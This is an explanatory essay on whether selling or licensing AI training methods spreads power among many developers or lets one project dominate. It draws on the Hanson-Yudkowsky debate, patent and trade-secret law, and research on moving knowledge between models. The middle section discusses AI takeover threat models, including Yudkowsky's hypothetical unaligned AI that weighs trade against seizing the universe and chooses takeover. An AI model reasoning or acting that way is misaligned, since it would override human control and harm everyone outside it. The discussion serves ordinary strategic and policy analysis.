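# Selling AI algorithms as intellectual property, and whether it leads to many AI powers or one

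## What is the scenario in which AI algorithms are sold as soon as they are created?

The sale of AI algorithms as intellectual property is one scenario for how advanced artificial intelligence could develop. Whoever finds a better way to build AI systems immediately sells or licenses it to other developers, spends the income on research, and then sells the next discovery too. Customers soon have the same algorithms as the seller, so no company or government gets far ahead and power stays with many competing actors. The usual contrast is a future in which one project keeps its discoveries to itself and becomes stronger than everyone else.

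An algorithm here means a method for building or running an AI system, such as a network design or a training procedure. During training, a model learns from data, which takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

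"Selling" an algorithm nearly always means licensing it. *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a licence as a contract that lets a customer exploit intellectual property while the owner keeps title to it, on agreed financial terms or for royalties. The owner can grant that right many times. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival goods, meaning that one firm's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others.

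### One discovery, sold or kept

Suppose that six AI companies of equal size each spend $2 billion a year on training. One of them, an invented company called Larch, finds a training procedure that gets the same results from half the compute. The procedure would save each rival about $1 billion a year, so when Larch offers it for $300 million a year, all five sign. Larch spends the extra $1.5 billion a year on research. Each rival keeps $700 million a year of its saving, which it can spend on research or on a bigger model. Before long all six have models of about the same quality, better than any that existed before. Larch or one of its customers may make the next discovery, and whichever company does will sell it to the others.

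Now suppose Larch keeps the procedure to itself. Its $2 billion buys training that would cost a rival $4 billion, and its next model is the best in the world. Larch uses that model for AI research, and it helps find a second way to halve training costs before anyone else has found the first. Larch's money now buys four times as much training as a rival's. After ten halvings that nobody matched, it would buy 1,024 times as much. This process, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, is called recursive self-improvement. It is the main reason to think that an ordinary commercial lead in AI might never close.

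The economist Robin Hanson imagined a hoarder of this sort in a 2008 post. The post opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which records an argument over whether one AI project could race ahead of all the others. Hanson's "UberTool Corp" owns a set of tools that improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it holds back its main improvements until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson was sceptical and asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

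### Many powers or one

If hoarding worked as well as possible, Larch would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a more specific definition, in which the holder has effective countermeasures against every move its opponents could make. Market share does not meet either definition, because a company could supply most of the world's AI and still answer to courts, tax offices and armies. People who expect AI to confer such an advantage are thinking of military capabilities, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction, billions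 of drones, and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation.

A project could have the advantage without using it. If it used the advantage fully, it would create a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a dictator, a runaway machine, a democratic world republic, and a moral code that enforces itself once enough people adopt it. So a singleton need not be a tyranny, and it may contain many kinds of people pursuing their own ends.

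A multipolar outcome is a future in which several actors hold comparable power through advanced AI. Selling algorithms is only one way to reach it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* describes another, in which outside factors such as international treaties stop AI systems from improving before any of them can dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects a government-led project to monopolise advanced AI, partly because rival states would move to prevent it. Its alternative, which it calls the Multipolar Strategy, relies on deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. Nonproliferation is nearly the opposite of selling to anyone who wants to buy, so people who want a multipolar world can still disagree completely about whether Larch should be free to sell.

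In a guest note to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated the lead a hoarder would need. He reckoned that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. On the same reckoning, Larch, with its $2 billion, would need a factor of about 5,000, or thirteen halvings of training cost in a row with no rival catching up. It would probably need more, since halving the cost of training does not double the output of a whole company. Larger developers would need a smaller factor. One that already spent $100 billion a year would need a factor of only 100, or seven halvings. Christiano's estimate is therefore much less reassuring about a very large developer than about the small team he had in mind.

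### The four claims

Christiano's note also comes closest to an early statement of the selling scenario. He argued that a small group with a technological lead will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its lead is enormous. He thought the group would usually sell or lease its technology to society at large before bigger groups overtook it, because a technology is more useful the more widely people can deploy it. He made an exception for war, when a sale may strengthen the enemy, but even then he expected coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. He did not discuss who owns an algorithm, or whether the proceeds would pay for the next one. Other writers have addressed those questions, but no single author seems to have put the whole scenario together.

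Put together, it depends on four claims:

1. A developer can own an algorithm.
2. Selling the algorithm pays better than keeping it.
3. The sales fund the next advance.
4. Wide sale keeps power spread out.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If Larch's procedure leaks in the first week, nobody will pay $300 million a year for it, and the ownership claim fails. According to *Who owns AI* (2020), developers protect their work with a mix of patents, trade secrets and open-source licences, and a trade secret has legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Larch would still lose its lead after a leak, because the procedure would spread faster than it could through sales. The world might then end up with many AI powers and no market in algorithms.

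Even if Larch owned the procedure securely, it might decide that the procedure is worth more unsold. Grace called the choice between selling and hoarding a key question, but she expected one option to be obviously better once the situation was known. For example, she thought a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seize power alone, even though writing could reasonably have looked like a good way to do so. AI companies may find the choice less obvious. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from the newsletter Big Technology, points out that the leading labs have so far sold their top models to any buyer, but suggests that a lab with a narrow lead may do better to reserve its best model for its own products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed that approach.

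The research claim depends on the seller having both a motive to do research and the money for it. Bostrom set out a long-standing argument in economics that a firm with no market power has less reason to look for new ideas, because it cannot capture their value. He was discussing the free release of AI research rather than its sale, and he also listed reasons to do research without a monopoly. A firm may want to keep its staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries, or it may own something that a new idea makes more valuable, as a mine owner gains from a better way to dig. The money might also be missing, since Larch might hand its licence fees to shareholders, or its five customers might bargain the price down until the fees hardly mattered beside its other income. The procedure would still have spread, but the next one would come later or from somebody else.

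*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives some support to the claim that sale spreads power: the creators of any powerful AI system have an economic incentive to duplicate it and sell the copies, which turns one system with one owner into many stakeholders and, in time, many systems. But those stakeholders can hold very unequal shares. Bostrom observed that if everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. Suppose that one of Larch's customers has ten times the compute of another. The procedure doubles what each can do, from 10 units and 1 unit to 20 and 2. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap grows from 9 units to 18.

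The claims are also in tension. The closer a sale brings customers to Larch's level, the more competition Larch faces in its own market, which weakens the case for selling. Secure ownership of the algorithms also lets Larch choose its customers and dictate terms to them, which makes them less independent than the claim about spreading power requires.

### What the buyer takes away

So far Larch has sold the procedure itself. It could instead sell the weights of a model it trained with the procedure, or keep the weights on its own computers and sell use of the model. People call all three "selling AI", but they leave the buyer in very different positions if the seller later objects, raises the price or sides with a rival. The spread of power depends on what the buyer can do without the seller's consent, not on what the contract forbids, because contracts bind only where a court will enforce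 them, and a foreign government may ignore them.

A buyer that has learned the method can train new models with it, at any size and on any data, and can combine it with its own discoveries. Larch can stop sending updates, but the buyer's engineers will still know the method. The method is of little use without compute, data and capable staff, but a buyer that has them becomes another developer, able to make both this model and the next one.

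With the **weights**, the buyer can run the model, copy it and train it further for new purposes on its own machines. It cannot work out from the weights how Larch produced them, so it has one generation of the technology but not the means to make the next. Some developers let anyone download their weights, usually under a licence, and such models are called open-weight models. The licence may be restrictive. Meta's licence for Llama 3, as ICLE notes, allows free use and modification but prohibits using the materials to improve competing language models. Enforcing such a term is hard, and recalling the weights is harder. In one scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, crowds demand the withdrawal of a dangerous open-weight model long after it has spread across the internet and can no longer be withdrawn.

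**Hosted access** gives the buyer the least. The model stays on Larch's computers, and the customer sends in requests and pays by subscription or by usage. Larch can monitor the traffic, refuse certain requests, or close the account. The customer gets neither the model nor the method behind it, only the model's answers. Those answers are still useful, because a developer can train its own model on them to gain some of the same abilities, a practice known as distillation.

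Grace imagined a company that sells versions of its AI to a range of organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. In a sense that company's AI would have taken over the world, she wrote, but the agents would be working on behalf of much of society. This is plausible if the buyers hold the weights, but if they only rent access, the company can cut them all off at once. Hosted access also lets Larch sell and hoard at the same time. It can rent out the model, keep the procedure secret, and spend the income on finding a better one.

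## Can progress in AI be passed from one developer to another?

Larch's sale spreads progress only if its customers can use the procedure in their own systems, and even then it may not stop one company from leaving the rest behind. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about both points in late 2008. Yudkowsky put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at more than 10%, while Hanson put it at less than 1%. They differed partly because they disagreed about whether developers, or the AIs themselves, could trade improvements. AI research since then has tested some of each man's predictions.

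### War, trade and the shape of the technology

Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars" was about brain emulations, computer copies of individual human brains that could do a person's work. He was answering Yudkowsky and also Carl Shulman, who doubted that any president who understood the stakes would leave such a technology to a private firm. Hanson pointed out that every new technology gives some people a lead over others, so anyone can describe any technology as a war. A group that believes its rivals will accept only total victory stops sharing with them, tolerates less dissent at home and puts everything it has into getting ahead. Its rivals then have good reason to do the same. "A total war is a self-fulfilling prophecy," he wrote. Such a war need not involve much fighting, since one side may grow quietly for years and turn its resources into military power only at the end.

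He wanted the companies that developed emulations to seek profits for their shareholders instead, and to let themselves depend on one another because they expected other companies to do the same. He argued that most conflicts in modern societies already work like this, and that local winners rarely do the losers much harm. Larch's sale depends on the same expectation. Its five rivals build their next models with a procedure they license from Larch, and Larch comes to rely on their fees. If one of the six companies came to believe that another was preparing to dominate it, it would have a reason to stop trading, even if that belief was wrong.

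Yudkowsky preferred the phrase "winner take all" to "total tech war", because a party can win everything without any fighting. Hanson replied that it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you. Yudkowsky's main objection was that beliefs do not create a winner-take-all situation. He called a technology winner-take-all if it tends to leave a single party with the option of becoming a singleton, whatever that party does with the option. He thought advanced AI was like this by nature, so people would end up in the situation without making any special mistake and would need a special effort to get out of it.

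Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a hypothetical AI that has no regard for human values and has just gained a decisive lead. Sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 units to the AI, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, so he expected it to choose the takeover. With these payoffs, if a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, an attempt would still be better for it than trading at any chance of success above 1%.

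But this conclusion depends mostly on assuming that the AI already has the lead and cares about nothing that trade would protect. Hanson accepted that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight instead of trading, and complained that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". The payoffs are also a poor match for Larch, which has employees, shareholders and a government above it, and must decide whether to sell long before anyone has a decisive lead.

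Yudkowsky's next comment is more useful for judging the selling scenario. He described three "landscapes", or ways progress in a technology might be distributed, which differ in what sharing can achieve.

| Landscape | If developers keep their discoveries | If developers share them |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | One developer pulls ahead by compound interest and dominates the others | The leader controls only a small part of total progress and cannot dominate |
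| Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One developer can dominate | One developer can still dominate after its next discovery |

Licensing can determine who ends up with power only in the steep landscape. In the smooth landscape, it affects profits and the pace of research, but many AI powers would emerge without it. In the landscape with cliffs, licensing may bring several developers to the same point, but the first to make the next discovery still gets the chance to take over. Yudkowsky similarly thought that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecies were possible only in the steep landscape. He placed nanotechnology in that landscape and AI in the one with cliffs.

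He added that a developer might leave a trading agreement and build up private advantages while following everyone else's open research. The temptation to do this depends on how much the others let it see. Suppose Larch's own discoveries raise what it gets from its compute by 15% a year, and the discoveries of each of its five rivals add 10%. If all six share and the gains simply add up, each developer improves by 65% a year, and Larch contributes less than a quarter of that gain.

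Suppose Larch stops sharing its discoveries with the other five companies. If it also loses access to theirs, its productivity grows by 15% a year while each rival's grows by 50%, and after ten years each rival is about fourteen times as productive as Larch. If it can still use their results, its productivity grows by 65% a year, and it ends the decade 2.6 times as productive as each of them. A company therefore gains by withholding its discoveries when the others publish theirs freely. Licensing lets the other five refuse to supply a company that will not supply them, which is an advantage over free publication unless the discoveries leak.

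A developer might also stay in the agreement and cheat. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined a team that produces working emulated researchers one day before anyone else. The emulations run at ten thousand times human speed, so they can do about a year of work in an hour. The team could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was withholding a method for running emulations ten times faster. Larch's customers have a similar problem, though it develops more slowly, because they cannot easily tell whether Larch has sold them its best procedure or its second best.

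Yudkowsky acknowledged that trade might keep such a world in balance. If each group got most of the research it used from outside, a 50% advantage in one place would not keep growing. Hanson wanted an argument that AI was more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and did not think he had heard one.

### Can AIs trade what they have learned?

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", published on 3 December, Yudkowsky observed that nobody writing a new AI program in 2008 could buy learned knowledge and plug it in. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but the program still had to do its own learning from them. He thought this would remain the rule. Two AIs running identical code might see an apple for the first time, form their own concepts of it and build further ideas on those concepts. By then their thoughts would be "written in a different language".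 AIs with different designs would have even less in common. Cheaper computing would not lead AIs to share what they had learned, because it would make it even easier to share the raw data and let each AI learn everything again.

He expected the same barrier to stop trade in improvements, because an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs on different code. Each AI would therefore keep its improvements to itself and use them to make more, and a small lead could grow without limit.

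He made one exception, which covers most of what Larch wants to sell. He thought abstract insights would be easier to transfer than learned knowledge, and that a new general algorithm for a task many AIs perform might be well worth selling. He did not expect much from this, for two reasons. Only a few AI algorithms had ever come into general use. And an AI able to understand such an algorithm and build it into itself would already be able to do AI research, so the explosive growth he feared should have begun before there were many such AIs to trade with. The second reason assumes that the AIs do the buying. In the selling scenario, human engineers can buy a training procedure and use it to build the next model, even if the existing model doesn't understand the procedure.

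Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He argued that almost every technology first appears in a wide variety of styles, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settles on a design that later seems obvious. Large networks of users lock in the popular approach, and people who stick with odd standards end up on the margins. He thought AI looked diverse in 2008 because visionaries were building it. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards and share code, and loners who started from scratch to rarely beat groups that could build on one another's improvements.

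Hanson's earlier post "Friendliness Factors" lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap. Legal barriers to sharing can widen it, and Yudkowsky added in a comment that patents may prevent more than one party from using a good design. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. On this view, the selling scenario needs ownership rights strong enough to make buyers pay but not so strong that they keep buyers out.

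The next day Hanson tried to reduce the dispute to how much an AI system's architecture matters. By architecture he meant the system's most important, least modular parts, and he called the small, modular parts its content. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers share content and standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. For one project to grow that fast alone, architecture would have to matter enormously. Hanson thought that even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would be nowhere near enough, though together they would multiply it by about a million. Christiano also doubted that there would be a lone winner, but his later threshold of 10,000 was about a hundred times lower.

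Yudkowsky's 2013 paper in the same volume, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes two extreme outcomes. At the local extreme, a few secretive projects have incompatible designs, and one finds a basic improvement that the others lack. Its seven-day lead then becomes very large. At the global extreme, many AIs are similar enough to exchange knowledge and code, and each gets nearly all its improvements from outside. Few keep their innovations secret, because selling an innovation to many other AIs earns far more than using it alone. Yudkowsky compared this to Stephen King selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and buying other books with the proceeds, instead of keeping the novel to himself. The global extreme is close to the selling scenario, except that it involves no companies or licences, but Yudkowsky said he did not expect it.

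The paper also uses two comparisons to show the effect of sharing. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge from other countries. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Yudkowsky's case for a lone winner requires AI developers to be more like separate species than trading nations.

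By then Yudkowsky considered the global outcome "not completely unthinkable". He had been persuaded by Hanson's argument and by open-source chess programs, which had progressed faster because their programmers shared algorithms. He still leaned towards the local outcome, mainly because he expected recursive self-improvement to bring gains so large that other factors would hardly matter. He gave less weight to incompatible designs, so Hanson could be completely right about compatibility without undermining most of Yudkowsky's case.

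### What has happened since

Hanson's forecast about the design of AI systems did well. Most leading models are now transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. A better way to build or train transformers can help with language, speech and images, so an improvement has buyers throughout the industry. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on their debate about explosive AI growth ("foom"), scored Hanson the clear winner on the sharing of both algorithms and learned content, and gave him a slight lead overall.

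Hanson did not foresee that developers would converge on training models on enormous quantities of text. In "Shared AI Wins" he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he hoped that Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, might give AI developers a shared base. Cyc has played no part in the success of today's models. Each developer can collect much the same text and train its own model on it, which is how Yudkowsky expected AIs to get their knowledge.

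Several commenters on the retrospective therefore sided with Yudkowsky on learned content. One noted that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which would have surprised anyone who believed Hanson. Another thought it close to impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge except by distillation. Distillation works across different designs because the model being trained needs only the other model's answers. Defenders of the verdict replied that developers can merge models, sometimes just by averaging their weights.

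Merging works well only between closely related models. Suppose two teams start from the same trained model, and one trains its copy further on medical text while the other uses legal text. A weight in a given position still has roughly the same function in both copies, so averaging them can keep some of each team's work. If the teams had trained their models separately from the beginning, the weights in that position would probably have unrelated functions, and the average would be useless. As one commenter objected, most pairs of large models lack the common starting point and shared early history that merging requires. Another suggested that few people had tried to combine such models because they had been trained on nearly the same text, so neither would gain much from the other.

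Hanson and Yudkowsky were largely considering different kinds of transfer. Methods now pass easily between developers, as Hanson expected. So does a whole model when its owner releases the weights. Moving part of what one model has learned into a separately trained model is much harder, and Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on that point.

### Moving knowledge between separate models

Research in 2025 and 2026 has weakened that barrier without removing it. *Agora* (2026) notes that reusing a model's knowledge in a new architecture normally requires training on data, and it poses the problem of doing this without training. Participants must fill in the weights of a new model whose dimensions match none of 141 open-weight models from 32 families. They may use those models' weights and run the models, but they may not train the new one or use any training text. That this is still posed as a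 research problem suggests developers have no routine way to do it.

Gu and Chen (2025) looked for a way around this mismatch in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*. They concluded that differences between models strongly limit direct reuse of weights, so they worked instead with activations, the signals inside a model as it processes text. They matched the source model's signals to the target model's by meaning, then trained the target to reproduce them one layer at a time. They reported good results on four benchmarks.

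*Transport and Merge* (2026) also starts from activations. Its method feeds a small set of inputs to two models of different designs, estimates which neurons in one correspond to which in the other, and uses those matches to blend the weights. The blended models consistently beat the original smaller ones in specialised fields and in languages with little training data. A third approach, in *Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025), leaves the smaller model's weights unchanged. The researchers find the pattern of activity that represents a concept in a large model and use it to steer the smaller one, testing different strengths to find the best. This carries a single concept from one network to another, which is a modest version of what Yudkowsky thought so difficult.

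All three projects transfer knowledge from a larger model to a smaller one. That could help a weak developer partly catch up, but it is poor evidence that two leading developers could combine the knowledge in their best models.

*Cross-LoRA* (2025) gives a better idea of how much survives a move between models of similar size. It tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train to adjust an existing model for some purpose. An adapter moved from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to a Llama model with 3 billion improved the Llama model's results by 1.66%, and one moved in the other direction improved the Qwen model's results by 0.38%. An adapter from a 3-billion-weight Qwen model made the same Llama model's results 0.20% worse. Gains were larger where the two models shared particular design features and smaller for a Gemma model that lacked them. This supports Hanson's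 view that common standards make sharing easier, but the gains are so small that a buyer would probably do better to train its own adapter.

A developer can save more by building on its own earlier model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of several hundred billion weights that was partly built from its developers' previous model, Solar Open 1. The design had changed considerably, and the number of "experts", specialised parts of the network that take turns handling the text, had grown from 128 to 320. The developers copied the weights that still fitted, including those that turn text into numbers and back, and started the rest at random values. The new model reached a set level of accuracy after 12.6 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 21.5 billion when all the weights started at random values.

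That is about 1.7 times less text, but large models commonly train on trillions of tokens, so the comparison covers only an early stretch of training. The saving over a full run may be much smaller. The developers also had to train the new model at full scale afterwards. Still, their method does not require both models to have the same owner. Another developer could try it with an open-weight model, if the licence allowed, and would benefit most by keeping its own design close to the original. Each such borrower would have a reason to adopt the seller's standards, which is the convergence Hanson described.

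### The delay before a buyer catches up

This mostly favors Larch, because its product is a training procedure that customers with similar systems can adopt without receiving anything Larch's models have learned. Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs is therefore a weak reason to think that sharing cannot work for today's AI. This does not address his other reason, that progress may contain cliffs. In his most extreme example, which he did not find plausible, a developer finds a simple trick and has superintelligence five seconds later. No market could spread the trick in time, even if everyone's systems were compatible.

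Even without a cliff, a buyer has to train a new model before it can benefit from a procedure it has bought, because the procedure doesn't improve the weights it already has. Suppose training takes three months. If Larch sells the procedure on the day it finds it, all six companies can start training together. If Larch trains its own model first and then sells, its customers start three months behind. A seller that always does this stays one training run ahead of its customers, even though it sells them everything it discovers. At the present pace, its rivals might accept that. But if AI made research ten times faster and a training run still took three months, the same head start would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

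## Can an AI algorithm be owned well enough to be sold?

A rival willing to stay one training run behind Larch still has to agree on a price for the procedure, which Larch can't safely reveal before the sale. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they no longer need to pay for it. If Larch explains how it halves the cost of training, the rival's engineers can do the same without paying, but if Larch refuses, the rival must commit $300 million a year to a procedure it has never inspected.

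AI developers can get around part of this problem, because the results of a training method are easy to measure. Larch could take a model design and some data from the rival, train a small model with half the usual compute, and let the rival test it. The rival would then know that the method works at that size without knowing how it works. But learning that such a method exists might be enough to make the rival's own researchers look for it. A demonstration also doesn't protect Larch after the sale, when the rival knows the method and could keep using it without paying or pass it to somebody else.

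A patent would let Larch reveal the procedure to everyone and still charge those who use it. Trade secret law and contracts would let it reveal the procedure to a few buyers who promise to keep it secret. Copyright covers the code that implements the procedure, but anyone may write new code that does the same thing. Hosted access mostly avoids Arrow's problem, because a customer can try the model for a few dollars and still has to pay for the next request.

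### Patents on a training procedure

A patent is attractive because it binds companies that never dealt with Larch. A rival that worked out the same procedure independently would still need a licence. But nobody can patent abstract ideas in the United States, courts treat mathematics as an abstract idea, and a training procedure is largely mathematics.

American courts use a two-step test, which the Supreme Court applied to software in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) explains that a court first asks whether the patent's claims, the sentences that define what it covers, concern something nobody can patent. If they do, the court looks for an inventive concept that makes them more than the bare idea.

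In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes to show where. The court invalidated them because they applied generic machine learning to new kinds of data without disclosing any improvement to the models. In *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*, Crouch (2025) notes that Recentive's lawyer said at the hearing that the company hadn't claimed a new algorithm partly because the court might see that as an attempt to patent mathematics itself. Crouch thought the court had left open whether new learning algorithms could be protected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for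 Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

The law on inventions like Larch's procedure is unsettled, but the US patent office has become friendlier to them. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a panel led by the office's new director revived a Google application that the office's appeal board had rejected. The application covers a way of training a model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but found that as a whole they described an improvement in how the model itself works. It gave weight to savings in storage and to a simpler system, which is encouraging for a company whose invention saves compute.

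The deputy commissioner for patents then added the decision to the examiners' manual. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025) told examiners to check that an application gives enough detail for a skilled person to recognise the improvement, and that the claims include the steps that produce it. To get a patent, Larch would have to explain how it halves training costs, not just announce that it does. The decision didn't give Google a patent, because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, as Barnes & Thornburg noted.

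Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the patent office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. The courts have been less favourable. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit followed *Recentive* in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, a case about software that examines photographs of teeth. Sterne Kessler reports that the patents required training on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, which the court considered an ordinary part of machine learning. The court also said that greater speed and efficiency alone did not make the claims eligible. Those patents relied on neural networks that anyone could get from Google or Microsoft, so they were much weaker than Larch's would be. But the patent office's guidance doesn't bind judges. Until an appeals court upholds a patent on a general training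 method, Larch would have to sue someone to find out whether its own patent was valid.

Larch would also need a patent in each country where it wanted to enforce one. The European Patent Office treats an AI algorithm as abstract mathematics unless it serves a technical purpose or its design suits a particular technical implementation. Being more efficient than older algorithms is not enough by itself, so a general method for training models might fail, while a method for training a model to find tumours in scans would pass. China's patent office also rejects bare algorithms, but since 2024 its guidelines have accepted improvements to AI algorithms that have a specific technical connection to a computer's internal workings and make the hardware run better. Larch might do better there than in Europe if it could show such a connection.

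Even a secure patent would protect the procedure poorly. A rival trains its models in its own data centres, and the finished model usually gives no clue to the procedure used to train it. Larch might suspect copying if a competitor's costs fell, but it would probably have to sue to find out. Patent offices also normally publish an application 18 months after filing, which would make Larch's method available to developers everywhere, including in countries where it had no patent.

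### What companies did with their AI patents

Large technology companies collected AI patents anyway, and mostly didn't sell what the patents covered. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) describes how Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and others built up AI patents while publishing their research and giving away software. In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook had signed a brief to the Supreme Court that called abstract software patents a plague on the industry.

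They kept filing because a company without patents can't threaten to countersue when a competitor sues. One of Google's patent lawyers compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Deterrence had already failed among smartphone makers, and in 2011 Apple and Google each spent more on their patent fights than on research and development. Calvin and Leung also found companies using patents without suing. Microsoft offered access to some of its patents to attract cloud customers. Facebook tried to add a term to the licence of React, a free programming tool, so that anyone who sued Facebook over patents would lose the right to use React. It dropped the plan after developers objected.

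Companies benefited from publishing in other ways. Apple had trouble hiring leading researchers while it kept their work secret, and it began to publish in 2017. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems, hoping that users would rent its computers to run what they built. Both companies earned their money from complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it, so they could give algorithms away. Google received an American patent on the transformer in 2019, two years after publishing the design, but there is no public sign that it has charged the rest of the industry to use it.

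Calvin and Leung sketched three ways in which this might develop, which they offered as illustrations and not as forecasts:

- **Open research:** The threat of countersuits keeps the peace, and companies go on publishing because researchers want to work where they can publish.
- **Lawsuits and secrecy:** One large company decides to sue, perhaps IBM, which had many AI patents and a struggling main business. Others retaliate. Developers stop publishing, partly so that nobody can patent the next step before them and partly because a published model can be evidence of infringement.
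- **Patent pools:** Developers license their patents to one another and offer them to outsiders as a package, as the makers of DVD technology did. A pool could also refuse to license some uses, such as autonomous weapons, if it stayed within antitrust law.

AI developers became secretive even though the patent war didn't happen. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety. Other leading American developers now withhold much the same information. Some open research has survived among developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Patent pools have had little influence on frontier AI. Developers probably would have become secretive without any fear of lawsuits. Once a training method could decide who had the best product, publishing it helped competitors more than it helped the developer's reputation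 and recruiting.

### Keeping the method secret

Trade secret law has some advantages over patents for a company selling an algorithm. Larch would not have to register anything or persuade an examiner that its algorithm was more than abstract mathematics, and the protection would last as long as the secret did. The buyer would have to keep the secret too, so it would sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the algorithm, which is the usual answer to Arrow's problem. However, a buyer with its own research team may be reluctant to sign, because if its researchers were already close to the same idea, Larch could later accuse the buyer of stealing what they had found independently.

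Selling also makes the secret harder to keep. Suppose that 100 people at Larch must know the procedure and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any year. The procedure then has about a 90% chance of staying secret for the year. If all five rivals buy it and each also tells 100 people, the chance falls to about 55%. Larch could sue whoever leaked it, but that would not make the procedure secret again.

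Staff can carry knowledge away without leaking anything. In California, where many American AI companies are based, most agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable. An engineer who leaves Larch may use general skill and experience in the next job but not Larch's secrets, and with a training method the two are hard to separate. Someone who remembers which twenty ideas failed can save a new employer months of work.

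Trade secret lawsuits therefore tend to focus on documents, because copying them leaves a record. Calvin and Leung mentioned two such lawsuits from the self-driving car industry, *Waymo v. Uber* and *Baidu v. JingChi*. Waymo accused a former engineer of downloading thousands of files before starting a company that Uber bought, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Developers of language models have since filed similar lawsuits. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had taken confidential material before a planned move to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Such lawsuits may deter copying, but they can't recover an idea that a rival has already used in its training code.

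Trade secret law gives Larch no claim against a rival that discovers the procedure independently or works it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully. In AI, this may not take long. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites an October 2025 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months. That gap measures what the models could do, and need not mean that anyone had rediscovered particular methods, but it suggests that whatever the leaders were hiding kept them ahead for months rather than years.

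Buyers will pay less for an algorithm if they expect to discover it themselves. A rival that would save $1 billion a year with Larch's procedure, but expects to find it independently in six months, gains about $500 million by buying now. It might pay for a six-month license at a rate of $300 million a year, but it would be foolish to sign a ten-year contract at that rate unless it could leave early.

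A careless buyer can be stuck paying for much longer. In 1959 an American court held that the maker of Listerine had to keep paying royalties for the mouthwash's formula, even though it had long been public, because the contract tied payment to sales and not to secrecy. Larch would like a contract like this, but well-advised customers would refuse it.

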